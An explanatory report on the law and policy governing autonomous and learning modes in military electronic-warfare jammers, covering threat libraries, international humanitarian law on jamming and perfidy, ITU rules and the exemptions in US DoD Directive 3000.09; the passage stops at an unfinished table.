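# Legal and safety limits on new autonomous modes in live electronic warfare

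## What electronic warfare is and what an autonomous mode changes

Electronic warfare (EW) is military action to use, protect or deny the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries radar, radio, data links and satellite navigation. It is now also called electromagnetic warfare in US documents. Armed forces need the spectrum to find targets, steer aircraft and communicate, so each side tries to protect its own use of it and disrupt the other's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides EW into electronic attack, electronic protection and electronic support.

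Electronic attack jams, deceives or disables an opponent's equipment. A van driver does this on a tiny scale when he plugs in a small GPS jammer so that his employer cannot track the van. Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working, much as a home wifi router moves to a clearer channel when the neighbours' routers crowd the old one. Electronic support means finding out who is transmitting, from where, and with what equipment. A simple example is the radar detector that beeps when it picks up a police speed gun. Military aircraft carry a far more capable version, the radar warning receiver, and an aircraft that also carries a jammer can respond to the signals the receiver detects.

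### The library and the people who maintain it

A conventional system works from a threat library, a stored list of known signals with the approved response to each. When the receiver picks up a signal, software compares its features with the list, and if it finds a match, the jammer transmits the stored response. The US Air Force keeps its libraries in mission data files, and Weichel (2026), in *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing*, describes the careful work of validating and verifying them.

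That work happens between missions. Air Combat Command's *Breaking AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a cycle in which the Air Force detects a threat's emissions, analyses what they mean for its aircraft, reprograms the files and sends the changes to units. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida does this for more than 70 systems. For years it updated F-15s and B-52s every quarter. Its commander in 2023, Colonel Joshua Koslov, wanted new files out within three hours of a pilot meeting a new threat, a goal he called a moonshot, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, repeated the goal a year later. By September 2025, Fenner reported that the wing had halved the time for some reprogramming, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), but the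 public account doesn't give the original time.

The human side of the process can fail too. Koslov described an exercise in which a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from its files and "lost" several aircraft. The wing sent a corrected file in time for the next day's flying, but nobody in the unit knew it had arrived or loaded it, and the fighters lost again. On the third attempt, with the new file loaded, they survived.

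### Why new signals strain the process

The library made sense when changing a radar meant changing its hardware. Engineers can now change a radar's behaviour with new software, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Russia and others increasingly use and export such radars. Militaries also reserve some settings for wartime so that nobody can catalogue them in peacetime. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a case from F-35 patrols on NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intelligence officers had told the pilots that a Russian-made SA-20 air defence system was there, but the jet did not identify it as one, possibly because the system's operators had switched it to a mode that the Air Force had never recorded. The F-35 flagged the unknown object, and ground staff then updated the data so that NATO aircraft could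 recognise it.

Those patrols were not under fire, but in combat the first encounter may be the only one. Shephard's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* reports a warning from Karen Haigh, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on the subject, that new emitters can kill in under a minute. Even if the wing always met its three-hour goal, it would protect the next flight, not the one that ran into the new signal. Moving the data is another obstacle. Koslov expected terabytes of it and said no existing link could carry it back from the front fast enough. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study from the RAND research institute, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded that for the most advanced threats the Air Force must detect a change and produce a response within seconds to minutes.

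*Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) defines a cognitive system as one that understands and predicts its radio environment, makes goal-directed decisions and learns from its own actions, at the pace of the mission and with minimal human supervision. A system must meet all of these conditions. Others use the term more loosely. Trevithick's lowest tier of cognitive EW is a system that only records unknown emissions and does some early processing for engineers, and companies apply the word to products that recognise signals but transmit nothing. The strict sense raises the hard questions of law and testing, because only systems that meet it change their behaviour after people have finished checking them.

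In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two programmes to replace laboratory-made countermeasures with ones that a system would devise in the field. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures dealt with unknown radars, and DARPA's *BLADE* page describes the same approach to radio communications. In *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract*, BAE Systems announced plans to move the radar work onto fifth-generation fighters. It is not publicly known whether that happened. In 2023 Koslov still thought a box that reprograms itself at the front was "pretty far away".

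### Automated, autonomous and learning

People often use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but much of the argument about approval depends on the difference. C4ISRNet's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reports how the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, distinguished them in its 2016 study of autonomy. The board held that an automated system follows fixed rules and cannot deviate from them, while an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals. By this definition, a jammer that plays the stored response to a matched signal is automated, even if no crew member touches a button.

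An autonomous mode is a setting in which the system chooses and carries out a response without an operator approving it. People may still set the limits and switch the mode on and off. An earlier report from the same board, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, described autonomy as automation of a function within programmed limits and stressed that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level.

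Learning is separate from autonomy, and a system can have either one without the other. On the podcast From the Crows' Nest, Haigh gave the example of an airport body scanner. Engineers trained its AI model on real passengers and real weapons, but the model is now static, and nobody may alter it without full certification. Trevithick describes a Lockheed Martin flight test in which an AI model on an F-35 proposed identifications for ambiguous signals. Engineers then retrained the model within minutes to recognise a new class of emitter, in time for the next flight, but it only advised the pilot. The trouble is greatest when a system both learns and acts alone in the air.

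### One jammer, four versions

Suppose a military transport aircraft carries a jammer to protect itself. On a supply flight, the receiver picks up a radar signal that matches nothing in its library of known signals. The crew has already set the jammer to respond immediately, without anyone approving the particular response. The jammer's response depends on how engineers built it.

- Version A has no answer on that flight. It can warn the crew of an unidentified emitter and record the signal. Engineers later analyse the recording, write a response, check it and add a library entry, which the aircraft carries next time.
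- Version B has a model that engineers trained beforehand and then froze. The model estimates which stored response is likeliest to work against the strange signal, and the jammer transmits that one.
- Version C composes a response of its own, perhaps one that no engineer has ever seen. It does so within approved limits, the bounds on place, time, frequency, power and target type within which people have cleared the mode to act.
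- Version D does what C does and keeps learning in flight. It compares the effect it expected with the effect it seems to have had, and adjusts its model before the next signal arrives.

The change from A to B is smaller than it looks. People have examined every response that B can transmit, so B can err only by sending a sound response to a signal that did not call for it. C creates new responses, and people have examined only the limits on them. By the board's test, A is automated and C is plainly autonomous. B is harder to classify because it selects responses but does not compose them.

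D adds the problem that approval becomes outdated. Two aircraft could leave the same base with identical jammers and return with jammers that behave differently, because each learned from the signals it met. The jammers may also learn poorly. As Haigh points out in the interview, a jammer cannot directly measure how well an enemy radar is still tracking the aircraft and has to infer it, so it learns from estimates of its own results. She accepts that evaluators must assure the learning process, because the model will keep changing after they test it.

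Only D meets her strict definition of cognitive EW. Her own scale is similar, running from lookup through mission-aware and adaptive decisions to fully cognitive ones, and she advises developers to move along it in small steps. Real products will not fit neatly into these categories. A jammer might behave like B against radars and like C against radios, or change from one to the other with a software update.

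### What is publicly known to be in service

The closest real parallel is Angry Kitten, a US jamming pod that began as a training tool for imitating enemy jammers. The Air Force has tested it on the HC-130J, a rescue aircraft built on the C-130 transport. *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that an operational assessment found the pod "potentially effective and suitable" on that aircraft, and that testers are now sending it new files by satellite between sorties, where the older process took days. During earlier trials, engineers aboard the aircraft changed the pod's responses in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* quotes one of them on watching the changes take effect. All of this is a very fast form of version A, because people still write the responses.

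In 2026, US Central Command released a photograph of an F-16 carrying the same pod on 14 March during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Trevithick calls this the pod's combat debut, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that the picture indicates a possible first use in combat. The photograph shows that the pod flew, but not how it chose its responses or whether they worked. In 2013, researchers at Georgia Tech, where the pod originated, spoke of machine learning that would pick the best response. Tegler repeats those hopes, but the official accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe files that people prepare and update.

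Officials have confirmed one wartime use of AI close to electronic warfare. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that his staff had used AI tools since the first day of the Iran campaign to move threat intelligence into cockpits. The tools do in two or three seconds a job that used to take 20 to 30 minutes, and he credited them with saving "a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He mentioned data behind that claim, but the published account doesn't include it. The tools inform crews and don't do any jamming. Britain's defence ministry likewise describes Project DEEP THOUGHT, which applies AI to EW data, as support for commanders' decisions (UA.News, *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*).

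Companies make stronger claims, which deserve more caution. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Raytheon finished flight tests of CADS, an AI addition to a radar warning receiver, in February 2025 and expected the Air Force to buy it that year. One of Raytheon's suppliers has since claimed, in a press release carried by CoastTV, that the Air National Guard now has it on F-16s. The claim is plausible, but it concerns recognising signals, not jamming them. The strongest claims about jamming come from L3Harris. In April 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a demonstration in which a networked system located radio threats and jammed them. In July, L3Harris (2026) said that unmanned aircraft on a live test range had detected, analysed and responded to threats "without human intervention". One of the responses described in July was rerouting follow-on aircraft through a safe zone, which isn't jamming.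 Both were demonstrations by the seller, with no independent measurement of how often the system made errors.

There is strong public evidence that AI is used to recognise signals, but little that it is used to respond to them. This fits Haigh's remark in early 2026 that the field is doing much less work on decision-making than on understanding the environment. None of these accounts reports a version C or D jammer in operational service.

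Secrecy makes that absence weaker evidence. Fenner would not say how effective a new response must be before his wing takes it further, and Koslov would not name the fighters that lost in the exercise. A government that had a self-adapting jammer would have good reason to hide it, since an opponent who knew of it could change tactics or feed it misleading signals. Outsiders can describe the approval rules for such a system much better than they can tell whether any system has already gone through them.

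### Four views on what should govern a new mode

People disagree about what must happen before a jammer like B, C or D is used in live operations. Some hold that electronic effects should face a lighter review than weapons that kill directly, because they rarely do so. Many lawyers argue that each new autonomous behaviour may amount to a new means or method of warfare, and that a state should check its legality before using it. Engineers and testers often prefer to approve a set of limits, show in trials that the system stays within them, and then let it act freely there. Others would keep any such mode out of combat unless the system outputs reasons for its choices that a person can understand in time to intervene.

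## International rules that limit jamming and deception

No treaty on the conduct of war deals specifically with jamming. Lawyers apply general rules that diplomats wrote with bombs and uniforms in mind, and until recently few lawyers had tried to do so. The University of Copenhagen's *Background paper on the legal aspects of electronic warfare* reports practically no academic work on the subject. Much of the detailed argument therefore relies on analogies to cyber operations, which lawyers have debated for longer.

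The main text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but most of its targeting rules also bind them as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states consistently do and accept as binding. These rules make no exception for software. A state is responsible for an unlawful transmission whether an operator or the jammer selected it.

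### When jamming counts as an attack

Military doctrine counts almost any jamming as electronic attack, but Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a post by West Point law teachers Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu on the academy's *Articles of War* blog, warns about confusing the two meanings.

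A commander who launches an attack, in the legal sense of the word, must apply the full targeting rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Operations that fall short of an attack carry fewer and vaguer duties. Israel's published position, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, is that the targeting rules apply only to acts amounting to attacks.

Lawyers broadly agree that physical harm is enough to make an operation an attack under international humanitarian law. Under rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an international expert group's restatement of the law on cyber operations, an operation is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The Czech Republic uses much the same test, according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page that collects states' positions. The dispute is over whether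 an operation that causes less than physical harm can also be an attack.

Under the physical test, most jamming is not an attack, because a jammed radio works again when the jammer stops. The air and missile warfare manual supports this reading. Experts convened by a Harvard programme adopted its rules by consensus in Bern in 2009 (HPCR, 2014). In Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026), Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, cites the manual for the traditional view that jamming radio or television broadcasts is not an attack. The manual gives little guidance on autonomous modes, though, because its rules don't explicitly mention autonomous weapons, as Pattyn (2025) pointed out in *The Manual on International Law applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*. That leaves general principles.

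The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes a similar view. Its closest treatment of the subject is a chapter on computer networks, US DoD's *Cyber Operations* (2015), which counts temporary or reversible effects as a sign that an operation is not an attack. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* noted that the manual gives the department's view, not necessarily that of the whole US government.

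The rival view is that disabling something can be violence even if nothing breaks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds this view for computer networks. Its lawyers point to Article 52, under which an object can become a lawful target because neutralising it would bring a military advantage, and a neutralised object may be intact. They also worry that if only physical damage counts, a belligerent could shut down a town's phones and banks without having to weigh the harm to the townspeople against the military gain. *Twenty years on* (2022), by legal advisers at the ICRC, describes the question as one of the most prominent debates of the past decade.

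Several compromises fall between these two positions. Most of the Tallinn experts would count loss of function as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. France announced a wider test in 2019, under which an operation is an attack if the targeted equipment can no longer provide its service. If the effect is temporary, the operation counts only if the other side must act to restore the service, for example by reinstalling a network.

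This matters less for jamming than for hacking. A radar recovers by itself when the jamming stops, so ordinary jamming is not an attack under either the French or the Tallinn test. Only the broadest definition, which counts any loss of function, however brief, would make all radio jamming an attack, and that is hard to reconcile with how armies have treated it so far. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, more than a decade of talks has not produced a common understanding of "attack" in cyber operations.

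In electronic warfare, the harder cases are those in which jamming damages nothing directly but makes something else crash. In Nijs's example, two states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. Beta sends GPS-guided attack drones at Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams GPS over a wide area to throw them off course, and one drone hits an apartment block and kills civilians. Nijs concludes that Alpha carried out an attack of its own, because it could foresee that some drones would crash and that people might die.

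William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, disagrees about operations of this kind, which he calls parrying. He argues that the defender only turns the enemy's violence aside and doesn't direct force at anyone. Nijs replies that the test is foreseeable harm, and that a defender who doesn't control where a drone lands can still foresee that it will land somewhere. Lawless and Nasu are sure that jamming is an attack when someone uses it to make aircraft collide, but consider it debatable when the risk of collision is merely foreseeable.

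Nijs's argument is stronger. The classification also determines who must consider the risk to the people in the apartment block. If Alpha's jamming is an attack, Alpha must weigh that risk, and Beta may leave it out of its own calculation. On Boothby's reading, Beta would presumably have to weigh it, despite knowing much less about where Alpha's jamming will send the drones.

The signal a jammer transmits therefore does not determine whether the jamming is legally an attack. The same response might confuse a search radar, which is not an attack, and a minute later pull a missile off course above a town, which is an attack in Nijs's view. A sensible planner will apply the rules on attacks whenever someone could foreseeably die.

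### Interference that spreads beyond its target

Jamming and deception can affect civilians because radio energy spreads beyond the target and civilians rely on many of the same signals as soldiers. Under the rule of distinction in Articles 48, 51 and 52, a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The law therefore treats pushing a weapon off course differently from steering it to a chosen place, even if the equipment is the same. Alpha aimed at drones, so the deaths in the apartment block count as incidental harm, which is not automatically unlawful. If Alpha had instead fed the drones false positions to steer them to a place it had picked, that place would have been its target, and picking a civilian target would have broken the rule.

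Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective, those using means that cannot be directed at one, and those whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Nijs thinks the first two categories do not apply to his example because Alpha was aiming at the drones. That seems right for a jammer that switches on when drones approach. It is much less clear for one that jams a whole region for weeks in case drones appear, assuming such jamming is an attack at all.

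Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule covers death, injury and damage to objects. Cutting off a town's phone signal for an hour causes none of these harms unless, for example, someone dies because they cannot call an ambulance, or unless loss of function counts as damage. The same question about loss of function arises in the dispute over the meaning of "attack".

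Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is difficult even when everyone agrees on what to count. Nijs notes that the defender may not know where the drones will fall, or whether they carry a second navigation system that makes the jamming useless. Doubt about whether the jamming will work makes the military advantage less concrete, so the law tolerates less civilian harm in return for it. This applies to version C, the jammer that composes its own responses. An untried response has, almost by definition, an uncertain chance of working, so it should justify less collateral harm than a proven one.

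Article 57 requires an attacker to choose the available and feasible means that spare civilians most. If Alpha's headquarters is in a crowded district, Alpha may have to consider guns, missiles or lasers that it expects to do less harm than jamming. Nijs would also have the other side design its weapons to withstand known interference, and check this in the legal review of new weapons under Article 36.

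The Protocol's written rules protect airliners less fully over sea than over land, though hardly anyone would argue that passengers lose their protection over water. Under Article 49(3), this part of the Protocol covers warfare that may affect civilians and civilian objects on land, and otherwise leaves the law of air and sea warfare unchanged. It plainly covers an airliner that loses its bearings and crashes into a suburb. For an airliner over open sea, lawyers must turn to other rules, chiefly customary law. Customary law also matters for targets on land because, according to the ICRC casebook, important air powers never joined the Protocol.

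### Duties that remain when jamming is not an attack

Jamming below the attack threshold is less regulated, and Lawless and Nasu accept that in some circumstances a force may even use it against civilian radio equipment. Article 57(1) still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 requires a party to protect civilians under its own control from the effects of those operations. Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations", a wider term than "attacks", only against military objectives. How much constant care requires is open to argument. Bobenrieth and Watts, a US Army lawyer and a West Point professor, describe US military guidance on wartime cyber operations as sparse, especially for those below the attack threshold, so it offers jammer crews little guidance by analogy.

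Medical services have firmer protection. Article 12 of the Protocol requires the parties to respect and protect medical units at all times, and under the First Geneva Convention that means not interfering with their work as well as not attacking them. The ICRC reads this as a ban on intentionally disrupting a hospital's medical communications. The Pentagon's manual sets a looser rule, that forces must not knowingly attack medical units or unnecessarily prevent them from doing their job.

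Lawless and Nasu see a practical problem with the ICRC's reading. Hospitals don't transmit on a special frequency or use a special kind of wave, so a jammer could not reliably spare them by listening. People would have to tell it where the hospitals are and which networks they use.

### Lawful tricks and perfidy

Article 37 allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to trust that someone has legal protection, with the intent to betray that trust. Classic examples are pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian.

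In *Distinction and the Rule of Perfidy within the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Articles of War, 2024), Charles Coventry and Luke Gigliotti apply the rule against perfidy to radio. Transmitters that imitate a phantom army unit are lawful, like the inflatable tanks of the Second World War. Coventry and Gigliotti argue that a tank may also lawfully emit signals that suggest a pickup truck, because armies use pickup trucks too and the enemy could not take the signal as a promise that the vehicle is civilian. A military aircraft that broadcasts an airliner's identification as it moves in to attack is different, because that signal specifically means that the sender is a civilian.

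Coventry and Gigliotti argue that deceiving a machine is not enough for perfidy, because perfidy concerns human trust. This argument works well for deception that hides a target in the background, but less well when the machine labels the target an "airliner" and passes that label directly to a missile crew.

A system that composes deceptive signals searches for ones that make an enemy air defence crew ignore the aircraft. Crews tend to ignore airliners and air ambulances, so the system may well end up imitating one unless someone rules that out beforehand. This could happen without anyone intending a betrayal, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove perfidy. It would still do harm, because air defence crews would have a reason to doubt the next genuine air ambulance.

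Article 37 is also difficult to apply because it covers only deception that kills, injures or captures. A transport that poses as an airliner to get home may therefore fall outside it, while a bomber that does so on its way to a target would not. The jammer may lack the data to tell which kind of flight it is on. By contrast, Article 18 reserves the Protocol's special medical signals for medical units and transports, and Article 38 bans their improper use whether or not anyone is hurt.

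Distress signals have similar protection under telecommunications law. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life, and ITU members agree to take steps against false or deceptive distress, safety and identification signals. For a system that generates its own signals, the only safe approach is a flat ban on imitating any of these signals. Hardly any lawful mission needs to imitate them.

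### Peacetime and neutral neighbours

In peacetime, and towards states not taking part in a war, the ITU constitution is the main restraint. Article 45 requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with the radio services of other member states. Under the Radio Regulations' definition, reprinted in *General Principles of International Telecommunications Law* (2023), interference is harmful if it endangers the functioning of radio navigation or other safety services, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts an ordinary radio service.

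Article 48 then lifts much of this restriction by letting member states keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Those installations must still follow the rules on distress and on preventing harmful interference, but only "so far as possible". The text allows military lawyers to read that phrase either as a real duty with an exception for necessity or as permission to depart from the rules, with compliance a courtesy.

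Enforcement is weak as well. States may negotiate or go to arbitration, and the Radio Regulations Board, a twelve-member panel, hears appeals in disputes, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) explains. None of these procedures can make an air force switch off a jammer. The member states met in Doha in November 2026, and the agreed priorities listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) include AI standards and radio spectrum for lunar exploration but no change to either article. Lawyers disagree about whether telecommunications law still applies between states at war with each other. A neutral neighbouring state is in a stronger legal position because it has done nothing to lose its rights.

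The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, does not cover military aircraft. However, Article 3(d) requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they issue regulations for military and other state aircraft. The duty falls on whoever writes those regulations, which for an autonomous mode would include whoever sets its approved limits. Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war, whether they are fighting or neutral, so due regard matters most in peacetime, on patrols and exercises.

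### Version C near a civilian airport

Suppose the transport aircraft from the first section is on a wartime supply flight with the jammer in version C. Its route passes a busy civilian airport just across the border in a neutral country, where an airliner is descending through cloud. The receiver picks up an unknown signal.

1. Someone has to settle what the emitter is. It could be an enemy radar in a wartime mode, or the airport's new approach radar. Article 52 tells an attacker who is in doubt to treat an object that normally serves civilians as civilian. The jammer has a bearing and a set of measurements, and possibly a few seconds.
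2. The next point is whether the response would be an attack. Briefly blinding a search radar would not be. Diverting a missile already in flight probably would be, and so would interference that could foreseeably bring down the airliner.
3. If it is an attack, the expected harm must not be excessive. The crew's lives and the cargo are on one side, discounted because nobody has seen this response work. On the other side is an airliner full of people. The commander has to do most of this weighing before take-off, when deciding whether to allow the mode on this route, because the jammer knows nothing about passengers.
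4. Precautions come next. The flight could take another route, or the jammer could drop back to stored responses near the airport. A planner might assume that the airliner can fly on its own inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal. Lawless and Nasu say that opinions may divide on whether a commander may rely on such an assumption.
5. Whatever the jammer composes, it must not pose as an airliner, a medical flight or an aircraft in distress.
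6. The airport's country is neutral, so the ITU rules on interference apply to anything that spills over the border. The state flying the transport may argue that it did what was possible. It will have a better case if it kept clear of navigation and landing frequencies from the start.

Some of this can go into software as a fixed limit before the flight, and some cannot.

| Rule | Fixed limit | Commander's judgment |
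|---|---|---|
| Distinction | No response to listed civilian emitters, and none to unknown ones inside marked zones | Whether an unknown emitter elsewhere is likely to be military |
| Proportionality | Ceilings on power, duration and area | Whether the expected harm is excessive for this mission |
| Precautions | Stored responses only, near listed sites | Whether another route or another defence would do |
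| Perfidy and protected signals | No imitation of medical, distress or civil identification signals | Whether any other deception is lawful, given what the aircraft will do next |
| Medical communications | No jamming of listed hospital networks | Whether jamming a shared network would cut off a hospital |
| ITU and Chicago rules | No transmission on distress or civil aviation frequencies, and extra margins at borders | Whether military need justifies any remaining spill |

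Some limits in the middle column are more reliable than others. A jammer controls what it transmits, so engineers can make a ban on certain frequencies or imitations very reliable. A limit that depends on recognising something outside the aircraft, such as a civilian radar, can fail if the system misidentifies it, and a list of hospitals can be out of date. Frequency bans can also conflict with a mission, because stopping GPS-guided drones often requires armies to jam signals that airliners use too. A commander would have to lift the ban for that mission and answer for the consequences.

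## The case for lighter review of non-lethal electronic effects

Supporters of lighter review accept that the law of war binds whoever uses a jammer. They think a new jamming mode should pass engineering tests and a legal check, but should not need the extra approval from senior officials that the Pentagon requires for many weapons that choose their own targets.

The argument for lighter review is based on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an autonomous missile launcher and an autonomous jammer on an aircraft each misidentify an airport's weather radar as an enemy air defence radar. The launcher destroys the radar and may kill the technician beside it. The jammer disrupts the radar until someone notices or the aircraft flies on. Jamming acts on equipment, and many of its effects are brief, so people can often correct an error before it does lasting harm. Senior officials have little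 time for reviews, and on this view they should use it to review the launcher.

The speed of engagements strengthens the case for lighter review. Haigh warned that an unfamiliar emitter can kill in under a minute, which leaves almost no time to ask a person about each response. Delays in reviewing a new self-protection mode also put crews at risk, because they keep flying with a threat library that has no answer to the new signal.

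Militaries have also long used automatic self-protection. Conventional jammers can transmit stored responses without waiting for the crew, and some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a separate order for each burst. A force that accepts automatic systems that shoot missiles down has little reason to object to automatic systems that confuse them.

Many non-lethal electronic effects are harmless and brief, but Nijs's drone example showed that some are not, which weakens the case for lighter review. The case is strongest for short bursts that protect one aircraft and weakest for jamming that covers a region.

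### Which text is in force

US policy already adopts much of this view, mainly in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last revised in January 2023.

That revision may itself be updated. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting. No new version seems to have appeared by early December either.

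The 2023 directive is the latest version open to outside analysis, but officials may already be working from a newer one. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without disclosing the change, which became public when Bloomberg reviewed a copy (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the story).

### What the 2023 directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of target such as a model of tank.

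Version A from the first section counts as automated by the Defense Science Board's test. But a crew that sets it to jam every radar on its list has selected types of radar, not particular radars. If a jammer counts as a weapon system at all, version A in that setting is therefore autonomous under the directive, as C and D are. The directive's classification depends on who picks the target, regardless of how the system arrives at its response.

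A service that wants to build an autonomous weapon system must normally pass a senior review twice. The first review comes before formal development, roughly when a programme moves from trying out technology to designing a product. It requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means making the system available for operational use, even as a prototype, so a service can't avoid the review by calling a jammer experimental.

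At the development stage, the three officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the system will end an engagement or consult its operator if it can't stay within the intended time and area. For a version C jammer flying past the neutral airport, they would presumably want to know how it behaves when an unknown signal might belong to that airport. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for test findings, a full legal review, trained operators and evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

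Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of systems:

- semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms by engaging equipment, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way;
- under 1.2.d(4), autonomous systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E".

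"Materiel" here means equipment, and "non-kinetic" means without a projectile or blast. The exemption for non-lethal force goes furthest toward lighter review because it does not require supervision. An unmanned aircraft that jams radars could qualify even if nobody could intervene.

The service that wants the system makes the first judgment about whether it qualifies, and must document that judgment before development and again before fielding. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice but doesn't have to.

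### What the exemption leaves in place

The exemption waives only the senior review. Lawyers must still review the system's acquisition, and any later modification, for consistency with domestic and international law. The directive's testing rules and the general duty to design for appropriate human judgment still apply. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify the system in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

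Exempting a jammer from senior review removes a second opinion from people outside the service that wants the system. Only the rules for senior review expressly require anyone to confirm that a design accounts for risks to non-targets. Testers must still consider unintended engagements, a term that includes unacceptable collateral damage. But electronic attack is the kind of force most likely to affect bystanders, and an exempt jammer enters service without the directive's most direct check on that risk.

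### Ways out of the directive altogether

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. These are exempt from its testing and legal review rules as well as the senior review, though other Pentagon policies may still apply.

A programme office could try each of these exemptions for a jammer. It might describe deception that puts false data into an enemy's computers as a cyberspace capability. A rescue aircraft with a jamming pod and no guns or missiles might qualify as an unarmed platform, if the pod doesn't count as an armament. Software that only recognises signals has the strongest case for exemption, since it transmits nothing and so applies no force.

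The claim that the directive does not apply is weak for equipment that transmits. The directive expressly covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. Its 2012 version exempted "some forms of electronic attack" from senior review, and the drafters would have had no reason to include that exemption if they thought jammers were outside the directive.

### Does the exemption still cover jamming?

The 2012 wording gave electronic attack as an example of the non-lethal, non-kinetic force that needed no senior review. The 2023 version drops the example and requires the exempt force to comply with Directive 3000.03E, the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. That policy is mainly for equipment meant to stop people or vehicles without killing anyone. It excludes specific EW capabilities, including jamming, so an autonomous jammer apparently has to comply with a policy that doesn't apply to it.

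A programme manager would probably conclude that nothing has changed, since deleting an example doesn't usually narrow a rule. If the policy on non-lethal weapons sets no conditions for jamming, a jammer can't breach them and remains exempt. The directive's flow chart for programme offices supports this, as the relevant question is whether the weapon "only" applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, with no mention of Directive 3000.03E. Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that "the core of the directive remains unchanged" after the revision. That would be a strange description if every new automatic jammer now had to go to three of the department's most senior officials.

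A stricter lawyer could answer that the exemption now covers only non-lethal weapons as the Pentagon defines them, and that jamming is not one of them. Elsewhere, the paragraphs on legal review tell lawyers to follow Directive 3000.03E "where applicable". The exemption lacks those two words, which suggests that its drafters expected that directive to apply to everything they were exempting. They also chose to delete the reference to electronic attack. On this reading, the exemption would still cover some devices, such as one that stalls a car's engine at a checkpoint.

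The exclusion could also encourage a service to argue that jamming isn't a weapon of any kind. The objections already given apply here too, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because equipment can fall outside a policy on non-lethal weapons and still be a weapon.

The strict reading fits the exemption's wording better, but the Pentagon more likely meant the exemption to continue. The update could settle the matter by adding "where applicable" or restoring the deleted example. Until then, the choice of reading affects the four versions as follows, assuming each responds without the crew's approval.

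| Reading | Versions A and B | Versions C and D | The directive's testing and legal review rules |
|---|---|---|---|
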